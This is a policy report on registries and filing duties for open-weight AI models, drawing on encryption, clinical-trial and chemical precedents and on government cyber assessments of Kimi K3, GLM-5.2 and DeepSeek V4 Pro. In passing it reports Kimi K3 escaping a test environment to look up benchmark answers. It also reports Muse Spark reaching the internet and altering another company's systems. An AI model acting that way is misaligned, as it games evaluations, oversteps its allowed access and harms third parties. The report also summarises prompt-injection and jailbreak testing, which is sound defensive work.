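Suppose an official finds an unlabelled model and compares it with 10,000 registered models, none of them related to it. The test has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, better than most of the tests above have demonstrated. The expected number of false matches is:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

If an official compares a model with about 10,000 unrelated models in a registry, using a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, at least one false match is almost certain. If the registry also contains the model's true parent, and the test detects it nine times out of ten, the official gets a list of about eleven names, at most one of them right. A name picked at random from the list has roughly an 8% chance of being the parent. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the list would have about 100 wrong names.

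A p-value of 0.001 means that unrelated models would match at least this closely about once in 1,000 comparisons. It does not mean that there is a 99.9% chance that one model descends from the other. The more models an official compares, the more chance matches they should expect.

The official could demand stronger evidence. To expect only one false match per hundred such searches, the test would need a false-positive rate of one in a million. The p-values that Zhu and colleagues found for related models are far below that, but they are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. No benchmark described here is nearly large enough to check such a rate, which would take about three million comparisons of unrelated models without an error.

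A registry limited to the largest base models might hold 100 entries, and the same 0.1% test would then produce a false match in about one search in ten. This is a practical reason to keep small derivatives out of the search, even if the registry lists them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces false matches further by judging all the candidates together. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the method returned 2.1 models on average and included both ancestors 96% of the time. However, its accuracy fell in larger pools when a model had only one ancestor or none, partly because close relatives of the true parent look so similar to it.

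A court should therefore ask how many comparisons officials made before they found a match. If they already suspected one company for other reasons and ran one test, a match is strong evidence. If they searched the whole registry, the same score is only a lead. It could justify asking the developer for its training records, or for the weights so that officials can run a different kind of test, but it could not justify a fine. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement.

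A dispute in 2025 showed the need for a neutral examiner. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, the repository for the analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. A registry authority could choose its test, threshold and comparison models before any dispute, and let the accused company repeat the calculation.

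Even certainty that one model derives from another would not prove a breach. Cursor's Composer 2 derives from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot says Cursor had permission to use it.

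## What filing duties have achieved in other fields

Officials outside China have little experience with model registries, so evidence on whether people file, and on what officials do with the filings, has to come from other fields. The closest precedent is an American rule for people who publish encryption software, which cannot be withdrawn once it is online. Clinical trials offer better evidence on compliance because their registry is public. The EU's chemical registration rules require more safety information than the encryption rule or trial registration.

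### An email to two agencies

Encryption software scrambles data so that only people with the right key can read it. It also hampers intelligence agencies, and in the 1990s the United States controlled exports of strong encryption.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its export controls on encryption, partly to accommodate open-source software. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let people publish encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program, without a government review. The publisher had to send the bureau the code's internet address or a copy of the code by the time of export. A copy of the notice went to an office at Fort Meade, the National Security Agency's (NSA) headquarters. In October the department extended the exemption to free compiled programs (Federal Register, 2000).

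The bureau expected a notice to take five minutes. Publishers could upload the code as soon as they had sent the email, and they did not have to check who downloaded it. People who used the code had nothing to file. The government's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) explained that officials might spot-check a notification but would not reply to it.

Even then, export law did not suit public uploads well. A publisher needed a licence to email the code to someone in Sudan, but could post it on a website that people in Sudan could visit. China's draft export list is also less strict about open release than about a transfer to one buyer.

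### What publishers got in return

Sending the email exempted the publisher from export controls, and this exemption became more valuable in September 2016. From then on, published encryption code was outside the export rules altogether if the publisher had sent the email.

The benefit became clear in May 2019, when the US government added the Chinese company Huawei to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The Linux Foundation (2019), which hosts many open-source projects, announced that the listing did not affect its published software. It said that projects using encryption still had to send their notices, and that it was helping to keep those notices up to date. According to the Yocto Project's *Export Compliance & Customs Information*, the foundation has emailed both agencies about all its projects and posts copies of the emails online.

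An American notification duty for open weights could not offer the same reward, because developers can already publish weights without a licence. It would have to rely on penalties or on pressure from hubs and customers. China's draft export list resembles the encryption rule more closely, since a company that files can get an automatic licence.

### What the agencies did with the emails

In about 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, had to justify collecting the notices. Its *Commercial Encryption Items under Commerce Jurisdiction* reports that publishers sent about 230 notices about source code in 2008 and that BIS left them unsorted in an inbox. BIS did not review them or check whether anyone had failed to send one.

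The NSA made more use of what it received. Its staff spent about 115 hours a month sorting and reformatting encryption filings of all kinds, and used them daily to learn what products could do and to anticipate future needs. But the database that held the source-code notices did not track how often anyone consulted them. The document describes no decision that a source-code notice changed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not know what share of published encryption code people had reported. It had heard that many small businesses did not comply with the encryption filing rules because they were unaware of them. Its 2019 *License Exceptions and Exclusions* lists 230 source-code notices a year, the same figure as eleven years earlier, alongside 282 notices in a separate category for publicly available encryption. The repeated figure suggests that BIS had carried forward an old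 estimate instead of counting.

### Why the duty shrank in 2021

On 29 March 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped requiring notices for most published encryption code. It kept the duty only for "non-standard cryptography", which generally means proprietary or unpublished methods, according to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*. In *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), BIS predicted 80% fewer notices about published encryption software. Applied to the 2008 count, that reduction would leave about 46 a year.

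The bureau's stated aim was to reduce the burden on exporters while still meeting national security and foreign policy goals. The notices had taken little working time. In 2009, BIS estimated ten minutes for each one, so all 230 took about 38 hours a year and cost publishers a total of about $1,140. The greater burden was probably legal, since a volunteer who had never heard of the rule could break it by posting a program.

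The narrower duty also makes sense for gathering information. An agency learns little from hearing about another program that uses a standard, published method, but an unpublished method may be new to it. A law on open weights could similarly require notice of new base models and exempt quantised copies and light fine-tuning.

The surviving duty has a sensible rule on updates. A publisher who has given officials an internet address must report a change of address, but not changes to the code stored there. The same rule for models would spare Moonshot AI from filing a notice each time it corrected a file on Kimi K3's page. But it would also let a developer replace a model with a much stronger one at the same address without notifying officials, so a law on models would need an exception requiring notice of new weights.

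### Source code and weights

Published source code is as hard to recall as published weights, but an official can learn much more by reading it. A specialist can see from source code which encryption method it uses, whereas nobody can tell by reading a model's weights what it was trained on or whether it can help with a cyberattack. An official who received only a link to Kimi K3 would have to test the model to learn what it can do.

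BIS conceded in 2009 that without the notices the government could search the internet for encryption code. Models are easier to find because most are on a few hubs. An authority that checked Hugging Face daily would therefore learn almost nothing more from an email sent on the day of an upload. A notice about weights is worth collecting only if it arrives before publication or contains facts that the hub page lacks, such as training compute and safety test results.

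A notice's usefulness also depends on who receives it. The same email was useless to BIS but apparently useful to the NSA, which employed people who understood encryption. If a law required notices about models to go to a general licensing office, they could easily go unread there too.

### Clinical trials and the missing results

A company could run ten trials of a drug and publish only the two that went well, which would mislead doctors about whether the drug works. Registration makes this harder because the organization responsible for a trial, usually a company or university, enters it in a public database near the start. Outsiders can then see later if its results are missing.

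The United States opened its clinical trial database, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and in 2007 Congress required registration for many trials. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, sponsors must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date.

*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the registry held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, most of which the law did not require to be registered. The law does not cover phase 1 drug trials, the earliest kind, or observational studies and trials of behavioural treatments. Sponsors often register these anyway, much as releasers fill in hub pages that no law requires.

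### How many sponsors report

On 30 March 2026 the FDA, the US agency that regulates medicines, sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about trial results that appeared to be missing. The reminders covered more than 3,000 registered trials, according to Clinical Trials Arena, though some sponsors may have submitted results that had not yet passed the database's quality review. Almost two decades after the law passed, nearly 30% of trials were not up to date on disclosing their results (Serebrov, 2026).

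Reporting can be far worse for trials that the law does not cover. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found in October 2020 that 1,468 trials, about 90% of those due, had no summary results in the database. US law required results for only four of the 1,468. When the universities did post results, they did so an average of 981 days after the trial ended. The comparison with the American figure is rough, because the sponsors differ and some of the British results may have appeared in journals. Still, it suggests that registration alone does not get results published, and that a legal duty to report them helps.

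### Fines that nobody pays

The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $15,107 a day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A trial whose results were a year late could cost its sponsor about $5.5 million. In practice, the agency considers a fine only after sending a reminder, then a preliminary notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA's tracking page shows no fines for these violations in the past five years.

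Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes a petition by Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asking the FDA to be stricter. The FDA then began publishing its preliminary notices, but it refused the request to impose fines, citing its discretion.

Most sponsors report without having seen anyone fined, so other pressures probably lead them to comply. International ethical guidance for medical research has called for registration since 2008 and for reporting results since 2013. The National Institutes of Health, a major public funder, has its own reporting policy, and the government can withhold grants from sponsors that break the law. Sponsors also risk embarrassment. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* describes an independent website that monitors compliance with the law and urges visitors to press for fines.

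Outsiders can do this monitoring because the database is public and shows when each trial ended. The encryption notices went to government inboxes, and nobody could compare them with a list of all published code. For open-weight models, the hubs largely supply such a list. If the public could check whether a model was registered, researchers could name the large models on the hubs that were not registered.

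### Did registration change what sponsors published?

The registry has made gaps in the evidence easier to find. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* searched the registry for trials behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs, using details such as the drug's name and the number of participants. The search showed which trials had a public entry and which had posted results, and allowed a comparison of trials from before and after the 2007 law.

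The evidence that the law changed sponsors' behaviour is encouraging but limited. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability of clinical trials* reports that sponsors had published only 28 of 44 sampled trials that ended between 2002 and 2006, before the law. The study concludes that the law is working, but its full sample was only 243 trials, of which 73 (about 30%) had results in the database. It also found that many trials had flawed methods, which registration does not fix.

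Early registration could be useful for models too. A developer that tests a model in twenty ways can report only the ten most reassuring results. If it had to list its planned safety tests before running them, officials could ask about any missing results. This would work best for tests with a fixed method and a clear score. Developers also improvise attacks on their own models, and they can't list those in advance.

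The comparison with clinical trials fails because a late report is less useful for a released model than for a drug. A doctor who reads a trial result two years late can still change the next prescription, and the FDA can act against the drug. A safety report published two years after a model's release may warn people who haven't yet adopted it, but it can't stop those who downloaded the weights to misuse them. Drug companies also have reason to stay on good terms with the FDA because they need its approval for their next product, whereas a foreign developer that releases free weights needs nothing from American officials.

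### Chemicals, where officials examine the file

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires more from those who file. According to McKernon and colleagues, companies that make or import more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and report what it is, how people use it, and what is known about its safety and toxicity.

Companies comply with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, chiefly because they may not make or sell an unregistered substance in the EU above a set quantity. The European Chemicals Agency and the member states evaluate the files and can use what they learn to restrict a dangerous chemical across the EU. The most worrying substances need special authorisation, which is close to a licence.

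A company that describes its own product has an interest in making it look safe, so its filing may be complete but unreliable. Some registries send inspectors to check. The US programme for dangerous germs and toxins inspects laboratories to confirm what they report, and it runs background checks on key staff. The proposed American model registry would do neither at first.

REACH's threshold is also hard to apply to foundation models. Tonnage roughly measures how much of a chemical people may be exposed to, and producing more of it takes more factories and raw materials. Training compute measures the effort that went into a model, not how widely people use it, and one uploaded copy can supply the whole world at almost no further cost.

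Restrictions on chemicals, such as the EU's, work even if nobody returns what they have already bought, because users consume their stocks and have to buy more. Model weights never run out, and users can modify them. A toxicity test remains valid for every later batch of the same chemical, but a test report filed for Kimi K3 would not describe a version that someone had modified to stop it refusing requests.

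## What a registry can still do once weights are public

Before a model's weights are public, officials can test the model, warn the people who defend computer networks, or ask the releaser to wait. Afterwards they depend on the companies that distribute, host and buy the model.

### Eleven days in July, twelve in autumn

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that the company published the weights and a technical report on 27 July. For 11 days, anyone could use the model but the public couldn't download it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, this interval lasted 12 days, from 23 October to 4 November.

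No filing duty produced these intervals. Moonshot announced both deadlines on its website, so American officials would have learned little more about timing from a notice filed at launch. But Moonshot gave this warning voluntarily, and it could publish its next model's weights on launch day.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's evaluation centre, tested K3's hacking skills in July, before its weights were public. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) seven days after the launch and four days before the weights came out.

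One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, which the strongest closed models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

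The other test simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Breaking into it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. They also noted that the simulated network had no defenders.

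Officials had little reason to press for a delay after these results, since closed models already on the market were considerably stronger. The results were still a reason for small organisations to check their networks before 27 July, although four days is very little time to fix anything.

### How long a fuller assessment takes

Assessing K3 quickly meant testing it less thoroughly. UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone. The table compares this assessment with three CAISI assessments of other Chinese open-weight models.

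| Model | Released | Assessment published | Interval | What the testers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI tested it in April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | At most 30 days from the start of testing | Nine benchmarks in five fields |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Dated 8 July 2026, but contains a figure from 17 July | Apparently at least 31 days | General skills, hacking, resistance to hijacking, safeguards |
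| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Two hacking tests |

The intervals measure elapsed time, and CAISI may not have started work on the day of each release. Still, they suggest that a quick test of K3.1 Pro, begun at launch, could have been ready on 30 October, five days before the upload. An assessment that took as long as those of GLM-5.2 and K2 Thinking would have appeared between 23 and 28 November, about three weeks after the upload.

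*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for K3. An assessment of K3 made in July would have badly understated the hacking ability of the model Moonshot published in November, so K3.1 Pro deserved a closer look.

A notification duty would help testers most if the releaser had to hand over the weights with the notice. CAISI normally runs a model on servers under its own control, which it can't do with a model that exists only on Moonshot's machines. UK AISI also planned to run its standard tests on K3 once the weights were public. If a law gave testers the weights 30 days before publication, they would have about as long as CAISI apparently needed to test GLM-5.2.

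### What CAISI learned without a filing

CAISI did not need a registry or Z.AI's permission to examine GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on cloud servers, and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.AI's published scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It later scored 24% on the same benchmark in the joint test, so differences of two or three points mean little.

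Z.AI had published no results on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. CAISI supplied results on all three. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical attack-building tasks. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

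Independent tests can also correct a developer's account. V4 Pro matched closed models about two months old in DeepSeek's figures, but CAISI (2026) placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included two whose questions are not public. On a well-known public test of software repair, V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test, in which models translate programs into other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

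Part of that difference may reflect a harder test. But DeepSeek could still have misled a registry by filing accurate scores from benchmarks that suited its model. An official who relied on the filing would have placed V4 Pro six months too close to the frontier.

Even evidence about use came from the hub. CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Private testers can also evaluate released models. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3 on tasks ranging from short technical exercises to an open-ended search for flaws in real targets.

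Besides training compute and data, a filing could include test results for versions that the developer never released. Moonshot trained a variant of K3.1 Pro without removing material on cyberattacks, and that variant solved 90.5% of the tasks in an exploitation test. Comparing the variant with the released model shows how much the removal achieved, but outsiders can do this only because Moonshot disclosed the results. A registry could require such comparisons. Officials could also see at once that a company like Z.AI had left the cyber field blank.

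### Warning defenders and asking for time

Network defenders already get a much longer warning than 11 days, because dangerous capabilities usually appear in closed models first. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

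An official who tests the best closed models in spring can tell hospitals and banks roughly what to expect from open ones by autumn. A notice adds the model's name and release date, which helps an agency decide when to put staff on call. Notices would be much more useful if open models caught up with closed ones. UK AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

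Officials could also use the interval to ask for more time, so that faults might surface while the developer can still correct them. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes an incident with Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a security test, the model reached the internet through a testing company's configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this 27 days after opening the model to the public. If Meta had released the weights on Moonshot's autumn timetable, they would already have been public for 15 days. Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August, after its weights were uploaded, for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

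American officials could do little more than make requests of a Chinese developer. Cheung and Wang wrote in August that the US government had no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect.

### Who can act after publication

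| Who | What they can still do | Can an American order reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Warn users, publish a corrected version, restrict its own service, change its next model | Yes, if it is American; otherwise mainly through its business in the United States |
| Model hubs | Remove a page or attach a warning | Yes for Hugging Face, hardly for ModelScope |
| Hosting providers and cloud companies | Stop serving the model, filter requests, alert customers | Yes for American companies, not for most offshore ones |
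| Businesses that run the model | Replace it or limit what it may do | Yes, if they are in the country and officials can identify them |
| Government buyers | Refuse products built on the model | The government can simply change its purchasing rules |
| Private holders of a copy | Delete it | Rarely in practice, because nobody knows who they are |

A government order has much more effect on a closed model than on one whose weights are public. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If Anthropic had already published the weights, closing its own service would not have stopped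 the downloaded copies from running. Khawam argues that export controls can still help with published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

The same limit applies to the emergency orders that Congress is considering. An order binds people and companies within a court's jurisdiction. It could forbid Hugging Face from distributing K3.1 Pro and American hosting providers from serving it, and officials could use a registry entry to identify the files it covers. But the order could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

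Commentators disagree about how much such an order would achieve. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says a ban would stop only legitimate American users while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights. MacCarthy replies that people mostly get weights from hubs or run them on servers owned by companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. MacCarthy argues that forcing a dangerous model underground would make it as unattractive to ordinary firms as anything else on the dark web.

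Both men are probably right about different users, since a bank will drop a forbidden model the same day but a criminal group with its own copy will keep using it. MacCarthy's argument is also stronger for hosting providers than for companies that only rent out processors. A hosting provider knows which models it offers, but a company renting out processors may not know what a customer is running unless it asks or looks. MacCarthy concedes that offshore facilities are beyond American law and would address them through cooperation with China.

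The developer still matters after a release because it will release more models. Moonshot says it removed the cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training to avoid advancing what freely available models can do. By its own figures, this removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points). The company was under pressure from Washington at the time, after the White House accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. No registry required the removal, and outsiders can't tell whether criticism of K3 influenced it. An authority that has a contact at the developer and test results to discuss can at least ask for the same restraint next time.

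Governments can also apply pressure less visibly, through purchasing. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, CAISI has agreed to support the evaluation of AI when the General Services Administration buys it for federal use. An agency that buys software built on an open-weight model can require the supplier to name the model and replace it if it tests poorly. Warnings can also reach businesses through their suppliers. For example, Moonshot AI's K3 page also appears on a Dell-branded section of Hugging Face, where corporate customers would see a warning before installing the model.

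### A defect notice for a model

When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maker or a security agency issues an advisory that names the product and the affected versions, explains how serious the flaw is, and usually links to a fix. Most users can't be forced to install the fix, but they have a good reason to, because an intruder would harm them first.

Notifying users is useful when a defect in a model harms them. If CAISI found that hidden instructions in an email could easily take over assistants built on K3.1 Pro, companies using those assistants would want to know, because attackers could steal their data. A dangerous capability mainly harms people other than the model's users. If K3.1 Pro turned out to be good at breaking into hospital networks, the victims would be hospitals that may never have heard of it, and the people using it for break-ins would want to keep that capability.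 Attackers might even use a public notice to choose which model to download, so an authority would do better to warn hospitals and hosting providers first.

The repair is also harder to deliver. A software patch may be a small file, but a corrected K3.1 Pro would be a new set of weights that each business would have to test again. The makers of derivatives would have to repeat their training on the new base, and a volunteer who made a compressed copy last summer may have lost interest in updating it. If a registry or hub linked base models to their derivatives, an official could list the models likely to share the flaw. The official would still have to test them, since later training can remove a flaw.

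An entry in AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, already comes close to a model advisory. It records that a scanning tool tested one version of Kimi K2 with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. It names Moonshot as the developer and Together AI as the company serving the model, so readers know whom to contact. The entry covers only three attempts per check, which is enough to prompt a closer look but not to estimate how often the safeguards fail.

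A registry could supply the addresses for such notices if it added a field that existing designs lack. Before publishing K3's weights, Moonshot worked with hosting companies and open-source software maintainers to prepare for the release. Developers could name such partners on the notification form. The authority would then have a short list of the companies most likely to serve the model from its first day.

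Notices also have to be public, or at least reach the people who need them. In June, US Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. An executive order had just assigned the assessment of models' cyber capabilities to a classified process. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, pointing out that its work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. CAISI published the K3 findings in July. If it had kept them secret, a company choosing a model that week would have had only Moonshot's account of K3.

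### How far a warning travels

An invented example shows what a warning can achieve. Suppose 70% of a model's use runs through hosting providers, and providers that handle 90% of this hosted use act on an official warning. The warning then reaches:

0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

Providers that heed the warning handle 63% of all use. Another 7% runs through providers that ignore it, and the remaining 30% runs on machines that no provider controls.

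The result counts a student's homework question and an attack on a power station equally. Hosting providers can read requests, block them and close accounts, so someone planning serious harm has good reason to use a private copy. If only 20% of harmful use ran through hosting providers (another invented figure), the same warning would reach 0.20 × 0.90, or 18% of it. If half of the people affected moved to a private copy or an offshore provider, the warning would stop 9% of harmful use.

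People can also use models without safeguards most freely on private copies. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The answer might not have worked, but no hosting provider could have refused the request if the model had been running on a private machine.

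For the largest models, these figures may be too pessimistic. Few people own enough hardware to run K3, so even a malicious user may have to rent it from a provider that an authority could warn. Low prices also draw users to hosted services. UK AISI estimates that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46 at Z.AI's advertised rates, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An authority has neither advantage with small models that run on a laptop, and most registry proposals leave small models out.

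### Records or paperwork

Supporters of a registry say it would provide attribution, early warning and evidence for policy. Critics object that the state would collect forms about models it can't control.

A registry is least useful for attributing well-known models such as K3, which is already known to be Moonshot's. It would help an investigator who finds an unfamiliar model on a seized computer, provided that matching methods can link it to a registered one. Even then, the entry would identify the model's developer, but the investigator usually wants to know who used it. The models with the most obscure origins are altered copies, and current rules rarely require their makers to file.

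*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to base their actions on a detailed understanding of how people deploy these models. The proposed registry entries describe a model as its developer built it, so they contain little information about deployment. A short yearly return from hosting providers, stating how much they serve of each large model, would be more informative. It would replace the invented 70% above with a real number and help officials judge whether warnings to hosting providers were worth the effort.

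The critics have a good argument that a filed test of how often K3 refuses dangerous requests may describe a model that no attacker uses, because users can strip a model's refusals, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. This is only partly convincing, because a company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can watch for abuse and close abusers' accounts.

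Parts of a filing still apply, however, to a copy of K3 whose refusals have been removed. The copy has the same training data and compute behind it, and it probably keeps most of the skills that testers measured in the original. An official who knows what K3 can do without its safeguards has a fair idea of what the copy can do.

A form filed on launch day that repeated K3's size, architecture and benchmark scores would have been of little use to CAISI, which was able to test the model within a week. A filing a month earlier, with the weights and the results of Moonshot's unpublished tests, would have let CAISI finish a full assessment before the upload. If the results had been worrying, American officials could have warned hospitals and hosting providers in advance, but Moonshot would still have decided whether to release the model.
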